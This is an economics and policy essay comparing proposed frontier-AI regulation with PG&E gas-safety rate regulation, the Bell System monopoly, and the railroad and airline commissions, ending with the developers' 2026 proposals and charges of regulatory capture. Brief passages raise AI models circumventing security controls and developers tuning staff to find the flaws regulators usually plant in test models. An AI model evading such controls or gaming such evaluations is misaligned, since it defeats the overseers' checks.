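- PG&E replaced 25 miles of transmission pipe from 2000 to 2010, where its original plan called for 165;
- the number of unionised maintenance workers fell from 302 in 1998 to 220 in 2010;
- inspections with sensors that travel inside the pipe fell from 54% of the miles assessed in 2005–2008 to 13% in 2009–2010, as PG&E switched to a cheaper method that looks for likely areas of corrosion from outside.

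PG&E's engineers preferred the internal sensors for high-pressure pipes, but the company described them in a document as "not financially viable at current funding rates". A company can earn more than its allowed return without neglecting safety, for example if sales are higher than forecast. But the excess earnings make it harder to argue that PG&E could not afford better inspections.

About three quarters of the underspending the staff alleged was in capital spending, the opposite of what the Averch-Johnson model predicts. Regulatory lag is a better explanation, because PG&E's revenue was fixed for several years and it could save cash by postponing pipe replacement as well as repairs. Someone drafting AI regulation therefore cannot assume that putting safety equipment in the rate base will get it built.

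Similar problems appeared in PG&E's local gas network. KPBS (2013) reported on an audit that found an average return on equity of 12.7% from 2003 to 2010, against an authorised 11.3%. The audit also found poor work and widespread breaches of the company's own standards. PG&E disputed some of the findings.

The CPUC had noticed the risk long before the explosion. In 1992 it approved all the money PG&E requested for replacing pipes, but expressed only a "fervent hope" that the company would spend it all on that work. In 2007 it attached a firmer condition to money for local pipes, saying it might disallow costs if PG&E left the funds unspent without a good explanation.

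In March 2015, two CPUC judges proposed in their *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision* (2015) that PG&E pay the state a $950 million fine. The final order cut the fine to $300 million but made shareholders pay $850 million for pipeline safety. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* explained that most of the safety money was for capital improvements that PG&E could not add to its rate base. The company therefore had to build the equipment without earning a profit on it. Customer credits of $400 million and about $50 million for other remedies brought the total to $1.6 billion.

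California now checks safety spending separately. Commission staff compare what each large utility received for safety in its last rate case with what it spent, as in CPUC's *PG&E Spending Accountability Report*, so that everyone has the figures during the next case. According to Utility Dive, the commission said in a later gas case that it would use accounting mechanisms, enforceable orders and compliance reports to make sure PG&E spent the money as directed. Unlike a refund account, which works automatically, a report helps only if someone acts on it.

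### Price caps and performance rules

A price cap is the main alternative to rate-of-return regulation. The economist Stephen Littlechild designed it for the British government in the 1980s, and regulators applied it to all of Britain's privatised network utilities. It sets prices by a formula:

Next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − *X*)

*X* is the yearly improvement in efficiency that the regulator expects. If inflation is 3% and *X* is 5%, the price must fall by 2%. The company keeps any savings beyond *X* until the regulator reviews the formula, typically after about five years. A revenue cap works the same way but limits the company's total income.

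Price caps weaken the capital bias, because buying a data centre does not raise the permitted price. They also give the company a stronger incentive to cut operating costs. This is good for customers when the company finds a better way to do the same work, but it also makes skimping on safety more profitable. If the hypothetical developer cut its safety payroll by $300 million a year at the start of a five-year cap, it would keep $1.5 billion instead of $900 million.

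The bias can return if the regulator considers the size of the rate base when it resets the cap. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has tried to prevent this since 2013 by adding a fixed share of most network spending to the rate base, whether the company buys equipment or hires people. If an AI regulator did the same, a developer would earn the same profit on $1 billion of safety salaries as on $1 billion of chips. The regulator would still need tracked accounts or minimum standards to stop the developer from cutting both.

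Performance-based rules pay a company more for good results and less for bad ones. They work well for things that customers experience directly, such as power cuts. Safety is harder to reward this way because the company often controls the reports used to measure it. Until 2007, PG&E's managers received bonuses if their crews reported fewer gas leaks, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. After the bonuses ended and PG&E inspected its whole system again, crews reported almost ten times as many high-priority leaks per year on average, which suggests that the bonuses had rewarded managers for not finding leaks.

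Paying Anthropic a bonus for reporting few dangerous behaviours in its models would encourage it to underreport them. A regulator could instead hide flaws in a test model and reward the company for the share its staff found, much as inspectors test airport security by trying to smuggle fake weapons through checkpoints. Even then, the company might train its staff to find the kinds of flaws that regulators usually plant.

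### Whether AI developers fit this kind of regulation

Rate-of-return regulation assumes that a company can collect the revenue its regulator approves. A local electricity company usually can, because its customers have no other supplier. OpenAI's customers can switch to Anthropic or Google. If competition lets the invented developer collect only $40 billion of its approved $48 billion, $2 billion remains after operating costs, depreciation and taxes, a return of 2%. The 10% limit then has no effect, and investing another $10 billion in computing earns only what customers will pay for it.

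To guarantee that the developer earned 10%, a regulator would have to keep out its rivals or subsidise it, and neither would make the models safer. Price caps also don't stop a company from selling below cost to win customers, and such price-cutting is one way a race between developers might weaken their safety standards. A minimum price could slow such a race, but it would raise prices for customers and protect inefficient developers.

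Some of the quantities in the formula are also hard to define for AI:

- Computing that a developer rents from Amazon is an operating cost, while the same chips in its own data centre count as capital. The developer would therefore have a reason to buy instead of rent.
- A training run could count as an expense or as an investment in a model. Treating it as an investment would let the developer earn a return on it and so reward larger runs.
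- A new chip can make old ones obsolete within a few years. If the regulator sets depreciation too slow, customers keep paying for equipment that nobody uses.
- Investors' required return is much harder to estimate for an AI developer than for a power company. An error of one percentage point on a $100 billion rate base is worth $1 billion a year.

Investors who financed years of losses would argue that a 10% return on the surviving assets was unfair. If the regulator agreed and raised the allowed return to 20%, buying more computing power would become far more profitable. If it refused, investors might stop financing risky research long before any price limit took effect.

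Price regulation would make more sense for a cloud company whose customers could not realistically leave, or for a developer that had outlasted all its rivals. Either company's output would still be harder to price than electricity, but the company could collect the revenue regulators approved.

Congress could adopt the separate safety account without regulating AI prices. A charter could require each developer to file a safety budget and have outside auditors check what it spent. Unspent money could go to a public testing laboratory, since there would be no approved price from which to refund customers. The regulator would have to approve the size of each budget, because developers would otherwise file small ones. Examiners would still have to judge whether the work had found anything.

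## Granting a protected monopoly, and what the Bell System shows about innovation

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was the largest price-regulated monopoly in the United States. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, carried most American telephone calls and made most of the equipment. They also ran Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor. Anyone who wants a single protected AI developer, free to take its time over safety, can cite Bell Laboratories as evidence that a monopoly can innovate. But the Bell System also kept other companies' inventions off its network for decades.

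### The bargain between AT&T and the government

No single law set out the bargain, and AT&T never had a federal charter. After its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of these companies and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. Its president, Theodore Vail, argued that one regulated system would serve the public better than several whose customers could not call each other.

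In December 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury sent the Attorney General a letter now called the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines. The independents survived, but mostly as local companies that depended on AT&T. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone mergers that federal regulators approved, and AT&T went back to buying its rivals.

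The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC to make telephone service available, as far as possible, to everyone in the country at reasonable prices. The act required companies to get the FCC's permission for new interstate lines, though it did not name AT&T as a monopoly. MCI, a small company that wanted to sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis, applied in 1963 and waited until 1969 for approval.

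Regulators used long-distance revenue to keep local bills low. Partly because of this subsidy and partly because incomes rose, the share of households with a telephone grew from about 37% in 1940 to about 90% in 1970. The subsidy also gave AT&T an argument against competitors that served only the busiest routes and did not help pay for rural lines. Telephone subscription did not fall after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984 and explicit charges began to replace the hidden subsidy, which suggests that by then, at least, universal service did not depend on the monopoly.

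### What the monopoly paid for

Bell's local companies paid AT&T a percentage of their revenue. AT&T used part of this money to fund research, and regulators generally let the local companies recover their payments from customers. In 1950 Bell Laboratories employed 6,000 people. About a third were scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of all the scientists and engineers in the country, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Because nobody knew which sciences would help electrical communication, the laboratory worked on many. It produced the transistor in 1947, information theory (the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry) in 1948, and the solar cell in 1954.

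A company with many competitors might not have paid for information theory, which anyone could use once it was published. AT&T was so large that it could expect to benefit from almost any advance in communications, and its steady income allowed it to wait for one. This is the best argument for the monopoly. But European telephone monopolies had similar protection and none matched Bell's record, so protection alone cannot explain that record.

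The Bell System also decided which inventions reached the public. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because managers feared that people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. Economists call this incentive the replacement effect. A company that already dominates a market gains less from a new product than an entrant would, because some of the new sales replace its existing ones.

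### Outside equipment and packet switching

AT&T's terms of service banned customers from attaching anything but AT&T-supplied equipment to their telephones. The Hush-a-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so other people in the room could not hear the user. It had no electrical parts, but AT&T said it harmed the service, and the FCC agreed in 1955. A federal appeals court overturned that decision the next year, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and did not harm the public.

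The Carterfone connected a two-way radio to a telephone, which let oil workers in remote fields make calls. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban it without showing harm to the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from Bell before connecting other companies' equipment. AT&T had some reason for concern, since badly designed equipment could damage the network or injure repair workers. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced the rented device with published technical standards, and any manufacturer whose equipment met them could sell directly to the public.

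AT&T was also slow to accept packet switching, the method the internet uses to send data. It divides a message into small blocks that can take different routes through a network. Paul Baran, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, developed the idea in the early 1960s for a military network that could survive a nuclear attack. He later recalled spending years trying to persuade AT&T's engineers that it could work. The Defense Department eventually built its own packet network, the ARPANET, over lines leased from AT&T. An inventor without such a rich customer might have had to give up.

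### Who delayed the mobile telephone

The mobile telephone does not belong on this list, because AT&T wanted to offer it. Bell Laboratories conceived the cellular system in 1947, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a history of the licensing fight, reports that AT&T repeatedly asked for radio frequencies before 1968 and that the FCC refused each time, mostly in favour of television. AT&T filed a technical design in 1971. Broadcasters, small radio-telephone companies and Motorola, the main supplier of private radio systems, then fought over the frequencies. The FCC changed its plan in 1974, 1975 and 1982, when it settled on two competing systems in each city.

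AT&T's monopoly still contributed to the delay, because much of the argument was about whether to let the company extend it. The small radio companies feared that AT&T would drive them out, and the FCC could not decide whether to give AT&T an exclusive right, exclude it or make it compete.

The economist Jerry Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what the wait cost consumers. (The study of reactor safety was by a different Hausman.) A simple version of his method is:

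Yearly gain to consumers ≈ ½ × customers × (price at which nobody would buy − actual price) × 12 months

He estimated that demand for voice mail, which actually cost $8 a month, would disappear at about $13. With 16 million customers, the formula gives $480 million a year, his low estimate. His main estimate, from a curved demand line, was $1.27 billion.

For mobile telephones, he used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993 to estimate what consumers lost in 1983 because the service had not already existed for ten years. His estimates ranged from $16.7 billion to $49.8 billion in 1994 dollars, depending on the assumed price and demand. He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had estimated $85 billion.

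These totals are rough. The $49.8 billion figure has a standard error of $22.6 billion, and the estimates assume that a service launched in the early 1970s would have had a mass market by 1983, when telephones were still bulky and expensive. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the paper, objected that the method requires guessing how people would behave at prices nobody has observed. He still found the low estimates believable and thought they justified close scrutiny of the FCC. He also pointed out that the paper omitted the benefits of delay. That omission may matter little for telephones, but an estimate of the losses from delaying an AI model would have to subtract the harm from accidents the delay prevented.

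Evidence from Indiana suggests that the method of regulation caused some of the delay to new telephone services. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* compares the services introduced there under rate-of-return regulation with those introduced under a looser system. New services appeared three times as fast under the looser system, and the expected wait for approval almost disappeared. But a count of new services does not show how useful they were.

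### Free patents after 1956

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell for radar and nuclear weapons work, lobbied against a break-up. In 1954 AT&T sent the government a list of concessions it could accept, and the 1956 settlement largely followed it. Bell kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

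Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Over the next five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the other group. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies.

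None of the increase came from telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Manufacturers could now use Bell's patents, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. The 2020 version of the study reaches the same conclusion and describes the gains in other industries as lasting.

The matching makes this good evidence that Bell's patents had held back small inventors in other industries. It is weaker evidence on whether a government can take patents from a monopoly without discouraging its research. Bell had already made these inventions, and regulated prices covered its research costs whether or not the patents earned anything, while OpenAI has no guarantee of recovering its research costs.

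### More inventors after the 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and this time AT&T agreed to give up its local companies. From January 1, 1984, seven independent regional companies owned the local lines. They had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories.

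Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the breakup was announced in 1982, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, and nearly two thirds of it came from companies that had patented before.

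Bell's own patents fell by 24% compared with a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have encouraged IBM to invent more and made Bell's decline look larger. Bell did produce more of the patents that later inventors cited most often.

The range of work also widened. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow categories, and the number of categories with at least one new patent grew by about 7% more in Bell's fields than elsewhere. Watzinger and Schnitzer infer that Bell had tried too few approaches, even though it had one of the best laboratories in the world.

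Research spending by telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4% to 6% of sales, which suggests that they were inventing more and not only filing more patents. Patents still increased by 16% when software and data patents, which other legal changes affected, are excluded. The same method shows a 15% increase in oil patents after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, but two break-ups are a small sample. The study does not measure safety, and its Bell data stop in 1990, so they miss any slow loss of basic research after that, including after AT&T gave up most of Bell Laboratories in 1996.

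### Why separation rules were hard to police

Regulators tried to separate Bell's monopoly from its other businesses in several ways before and after the break-up.

| Start | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Bell may sell only regulated communications | Telephone switches became computers, which blurred the boundary |
| 1980 | Bell must sell data services through a separate subsidiary | The businesses shared research, staff and equipment |
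| 1984 | Different owners hold the local lines | A judge spent years deciding what the local companies could sell |
| 1986 | Bell companies may combine services if they keep separate accounts and connect rivals fairly | Slow or poor connections are hard to prove |

The FCC worried most about cross-subsidy. Suppose one switch handles both telephone calls and voice mail. If Bell assigned 90% of the switch's cost to calls, telephone customers would pay for most of the voice mail service, and rivals could not match Bell's voice mail price. Accountants could defend several ways of dividing the cost, and Bell knew far more about the switch than the FCC did.

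Requiring separate equipment avoids that argument but can make a service too expensive to offer. In 1981 AT&T asked to run voice mail on its ordinary switches, saying that a separate system would take three years to design. The FCC refused, and the break-up decree then barred the local companies from offering voice mail until 1988. They began selling it in 1990, five to seven years late by Jerry Hausman's estimate. The rivals the FCC had expected to serve households and small businesses never did. Hausman faults the FCC for never comparing this loss with the harm from a possible cross-subsidy. He had worked for local telephone companies in a later FCC case, but it is reasonable to ask for that comparison.

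Separate ownership was easier to enforce because the local companies no longer gained by favouring Western Electric. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. But a ban on ownership needs careful drafting. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the law against railroads carrying their own coal so narrowly that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. A rule separating cloud companies from AI developers would have the same gap unless it covered shareholdings.

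### Could one protected AI developer afford to be careful?

Suppose Congress made Anthropic the only company allowed to train frontier models. Anthropic could then spend six extra months testing a model without losing customers to OpenAI. It could also fund research with no early commercial use, such as work on how models reach their answers, much as Bell funded information theory. Because of the replacement effect, a company already earning money from one model would also have less reason to hurry out the next. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might see fewer new inventions as a benefit.

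But Bell was careful mainly about threats to its own network and revenue. It kept the answering machine off the market and fought the use of a plastic cup that attached to the telephone, though neither endangered anyone. A protected Anthropic might delay a model that would reduce its sales and release a riskier one that cut its costs. Its executives could also describe outside testing tools as a security threat, and a regulator with no other developer to consult would struggle to judge the claim.

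Competing AI developers already provide some checks on each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Employees who think their company is reckless can move to a competitor, and a regulator can ask why one developer found a flaw that another missed. Granting one developer a monopoly would remove all of these checks. It would also narrow the search for ways to control AI, and if the developer's one method had a hidden weakness, every frontier model would share it.

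Protection at home would not remove foreign competition either. AT&T never had to worry that an American household would sign up with a Japanese telephone company, but Americans can download Chinese models. The government would have to block those models or accept that its monopoly was still competing with foreign developers.

The arrangement would also be hard to undo. Bell's military work helped it avoid a break-up in 1956, and the government did not succeed in breaking it up until 1984. A sole AI developer that the armed forces relied on could use its military work to make a stronger case against a break-up than Bell did.

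Congress could instead copy the way Bell paid for research. A 1% fee on frontier developers' revenue would raise $1 billion a year if the industry had annual sales of $100 billion, and an independent laboratory could spend it on safety research that everyone could use for free. The laboratory would need access to the developers' models, and some would refuse on security grounds, as AT&T did with outside equipment. Published standards for safe access, like those the FCC wrote for telephones, would let the regulator test whether a refusal was justified.

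## Designing the regulator, and what went wrong at the railroad and airline commissions

The FCC took six years to let MCI compete with AT&T on one route. Two other federal commissions kept newcomers out of whole industries. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) regulated railroads from 1887 and trucks from 1935, and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated airlines from 1938. Congress eventually abolished both. Much of the theory of regulatory capture comes from studies of these agencies, and critics now cite it against the rules OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for.

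### The Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887–1995

Farmers and merchants complained in the 1880s that railroads gave secret rebates to large shippers and charged more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 restricted both practices, required reasonable, published rates, and banned pooling, in which railroads shared traffic or revenue to avoid price wars. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which was weak at first. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates, and by 1905 the railroads had won 15 of the 16 ICC cases the Court decided. Congress gave the commission power over maximum rates in 1906.

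In 1920 Congress also told the ICC to keep the railroads financially healthy, and gave it the power to set minimum rates and decide who could build new lines. Trucks later began taking freight from the railroads, and in 1935 Congress put them under similar controls. Existing trucking companies received certificates for their routes almost automatically, but new applicants had to show that the public needed their service, and companies already on the route could object. Truckers agreed on rates through joint bureaus, which Congress exempted from antitrust law in 1948 over President Truman's veto.

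Farm goods were exempt from these controls, so economists could compare trucking rates with and without regulation. In the 1950s courts ruled that frozen fruit, vegetables and poultry counted as farm goods. Agriculture Department researchers found that trucking rates then fell by about a third for poultry and a fifth for frozen fruit and vegetables.

The ICC sometimes acted against the railroads' interests. In 1961 the Southern Railway designed larger grain cars and tried to cut its rates by about 60%, but the commission, under pressure from barge and truck operators, held up the full cut for years. It also spent a decade considering Union Pacific's 1964 application to acquire the Rock Island railroad, which went bankrupt in 1975.

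In 1980, after a series of railroad bankruptcies, Congress deregulated most rail rates and opened trucking to new companies. A trucking applicant now had to show that it was fit and its service useful, and objectors had to prove that admitting it would harm the public. The number of licensed trucking companies rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 by 1990. Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining work to a smaller board.

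The price of a trucking certificate is good evidence of the profits before 1980, because a buyer would pay only for earnings above what open competition allowed. The economist Thomas Gale Moore reported that the average price fell from several hundred thousand dollars in the mid-1970s to about $15,000 or less by 1982. Drivers shared in the profits. The economist Nancy Rose found that unionised drivers earned about 50% more than other drivers before the reform and less than 30% more afterwards. She estimated that union workers received roughly two thirds or more of the gains from regulation. Michael Belzer, who studies the industry's labour market, estimates that drivers' real yearly earnings fell about 30% between 1977 and 1995.

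### The Civil Aeronautics Board, 1938–1985

The CAB decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. The 1938 act gave permanent rights to the 16 major airlines already operating, known as trunk airlines, and mergers had reduced them to ten by the mid-1970s. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to enter scheduled domestic service, and the board approved none of them, according to a Senate investigation led by Edward Kennedy. It did license smaller regional airlines, but the trunk airlines still carried about nine tenths of the traffic. World Airways applied in 1967 to fly between New York and California at low fares. The board left the application for six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

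The board had no authority over airlines that stayed within one state. Kennedy's investigators compared their 1974–75 fares with CAB fares for similar distances.

| Route | Miles | Fare controlled by CAB? | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | No | $18.75 |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | Yes | $38.89 |
| New York–Pittsburgh | 335 | Yes | $37.96 |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | No | $13.89 off-peak, $23.15 peak |
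| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 236 | Yes | $28.70 |

The trunk airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually heavy traffic. The investigators thought the main reason was that Pacific Southwest Airlines put more seats in each plane and filled more of them. California regulated the company's fares, but more loosely than the CAB would have.

High fares did not make the trunk airlines very profitable. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights and serving better meals, and flew with many seats empty. From 1971 the board let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on some routes.

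Two CAB chairmen, John Robson and then Alfred Kahn, began loosening the controls before Congress acted. Most airlines and their unions opposed deregulation, though United supported it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978 and closed the board at the start of 1985. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that travellers gained about $6 billion a year, in 1977 dollars. But the industry concentrated again despite open entry, and after many bankruptcies and mergers, four airlines now carry most domestic passengers.

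### Four explanations of capture

In a 1952 article on the "marasmus", or wasting away, of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that an agency needs political allies to survive. The farmers and reformers who had supported the commission lost interest, so it came to depend on the railroads. Huntington thought an agency that relied on one industry no longer deserved its independence, and he proposed abolishing the commission.

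The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start, so there had been no decline. Their private pools kept collapsing, and they hoped the federal government would end the price wars and shield them from hostile states. His evidence is good for the 1903 law against rebates, which railroad lawyers helped write, but weaker for 1887, when Congress banned the pools that many railroads wanted to make legal. Another historian, Albro Martin, pointed out that the ICC refused railroads the rate increases they asked for before the First World War.

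George Stigler, a Chicago economist, proposed a general theory of regulation in 1971. A government can offer an industry subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes and fixed prices. In return, the industry provides votes and campaign money. A few companies with a lot to gain will organise, while each customer loses too little to bother. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry". In one test, he found that state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s were looser where farmers owned more trucks.

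Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, objected in 1976 that a politician would rarely give one group everything. In his model, the regulator chooses the price *p* that maximises political support *M*(*p*, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and increases with profit. The regulator stops raising the price when the support lost from customers equals the support gained from the industry:

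−*M*ₚ = *M*_π × (dπ/d*p*)

Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and customers buy 30 − *p* units at price *p*. A monopoly would charge $20 and earn $100. If each dollar of price above cost loses the regulator 8 units of support and each dollar of profit gains 1, the best price for the regulator is $16. Profit is then $84, and net support is 84 − 48, or 36, compared with 20 at the monopoly price. This regulator would raise prices in a competitive industry and lower them in a monopoly, which helps explain why both railroads and their customers sometimes asked for regulation.

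Deregulation was a hard test for these theories. Peltzman argued in 1989 that airlines had competed away much of their profit, so they had less reason to defend regulation. He admitted that trucking did not fit this explanation, because owners and drivers were still gaining a great deal when Congress opened the industry to competition.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, think scholars allege capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they object that many accounts infer it merely from an outcome that helps the industry. Their test asks the accuser to:

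- define the public interest in a way that evidence could challenge;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry sought this change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused it.

The CAB comes close to meeting this test. The intrastate fares show what passengers lost, and the airlines' trade association lobbied for the 1938 act. But the act also required the board to promote air travel, so some of the bias came from Congress. The ICC's record is more mixed, since its refusals hurt railroads as well as their customers.

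Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Abolishing the regulator makes sense when capture is strong, but better design may be enough when it is weak. They add that an industry can also capture a regulator by making it too weak, which they call corrosive capture.

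### Airline safety after 1978

In 1958, Congress gave airline safety to a separate agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The 1978 act ended control over fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in force. Kahn later calculated that accident rates in the first 12 to 15 years of deregulation were 20% to 45% lower, depending on the measure, than in the years before it. He was defending his own reform, but the downward trend is not in dispute. Railroads had a similar experience. Congress moved rail safety out of the ICC in 1966, and train accidents per mile fell by more than half between 1980 and 1990.

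Better aircraft and radar explain part of the airline trend, so these figures do not prove that competition made flying safer. Rose found that lower profits tended to go with more accidents, especially at smaller airlines. Competition may therefore put pressure on safety even where a good safety agency prevents an overall decline.

The split suggests that Congress could make AI developers safer without protecting them from competition. Jayapal's authority would combine economic and safety regulation, so it could be tempted to approve a model of doubtful safety if it worried that the developer might fail. Congress could avoid that conflict by leaving competition to the FTC and the Justice Department and making a separate agency responsible only for safety.

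Separation does not prevent the industry from capturing the safety agency, however. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI testing would probably need similar help from developers' staff.

### What the developers asked for in 2026

The leading developers each proposed a regulator in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for Congress and OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Microsoft's and OpenAI's chief executives endorsed his plan and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, according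 to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | The most capable models, with no figure given | Frontier models from any country; start-ups exempt |
| Who tests? | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI | A new standards body with a mostly independent board |
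| Who pays? | Government or a pooled industry fund, among other options | Congress, for CAISI | Mostly industry |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | Yes, under several possible designs | No | Not at first; later a model would have to pass |

Anthropic's exemption for small companies weakens the criticism that its plan would shut out start-ups. It also leaves a safety gap, because a start-up that spent $900 million a year and earned nothing would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was. Anthropic suggests adding a capability test later.

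The blueprint also offers ways to restrain the regulator, one of which would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. If an evaluator wrongly judged a model safe, government scientists could not block the model just because they disagreed, so the evaluator's independence would matter a great deal. Anthropic proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before evaluators may work for developers, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases.

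OpenAI would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release, but a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, her critique of the blueprint, points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on CAISI's staffing. A developer would have a reason to lobby for a small CAISI budget, which is how corrosive capture could work. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, neither state nor federal law would offer protection for a time. Anthropic would keep state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals.

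In September OpenAI went further and called for national rules that included mandatory alignment tests before deployment and prompt notice when a model circumvents security controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that large developers already do everything on the list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The size of this disadvantage depends on which companies the rules cover. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $40 billion of revenue would spend 0.05% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 4%.

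### Accusations of capture and the replies

David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 he called the FINRA-style body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait in line for approval while China moves ahead.

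Sacks renewed the charge on September 13, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without suspending antitrust law to "form a cartel". He also disputed the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* bases a similar complaint on METR's reported funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such a tie is a good reason for disclosure and random assignment, but it does not show that METR softened a finding.

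Sacks's critics could agree with him about antitrust. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

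History supports part of this worry. An agreement to train fewer or smaller models would resemble the airlines' agreements to cut flights, which also limited competitors' output. It might still be worth having if the models were dangerous enough. But an antitrust exemption should require public terms, government supervision and an expiry date, which would make it narrower than the one truckers received in 1948.

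In October 2025, Amodei responded to the first accusation by saying that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Sacks claimed that developers want an approval process to replace product liability, but Anthropic's blueprint would give no immunity to companies that complied, and OpenAI's rejects blanket protection from liability.

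Others defend the industry's involvement because officials lack expertise. In *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues that governments often do not know which questions to ask. Nathan Leamer, whose group is affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, argues that excluding developers would produce ignorant policy. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project replies that officials should collect information from the companies without letting them write the rules. This distinction is workable because examiners can require a developer to explain its tests without asking it to set the passing score.

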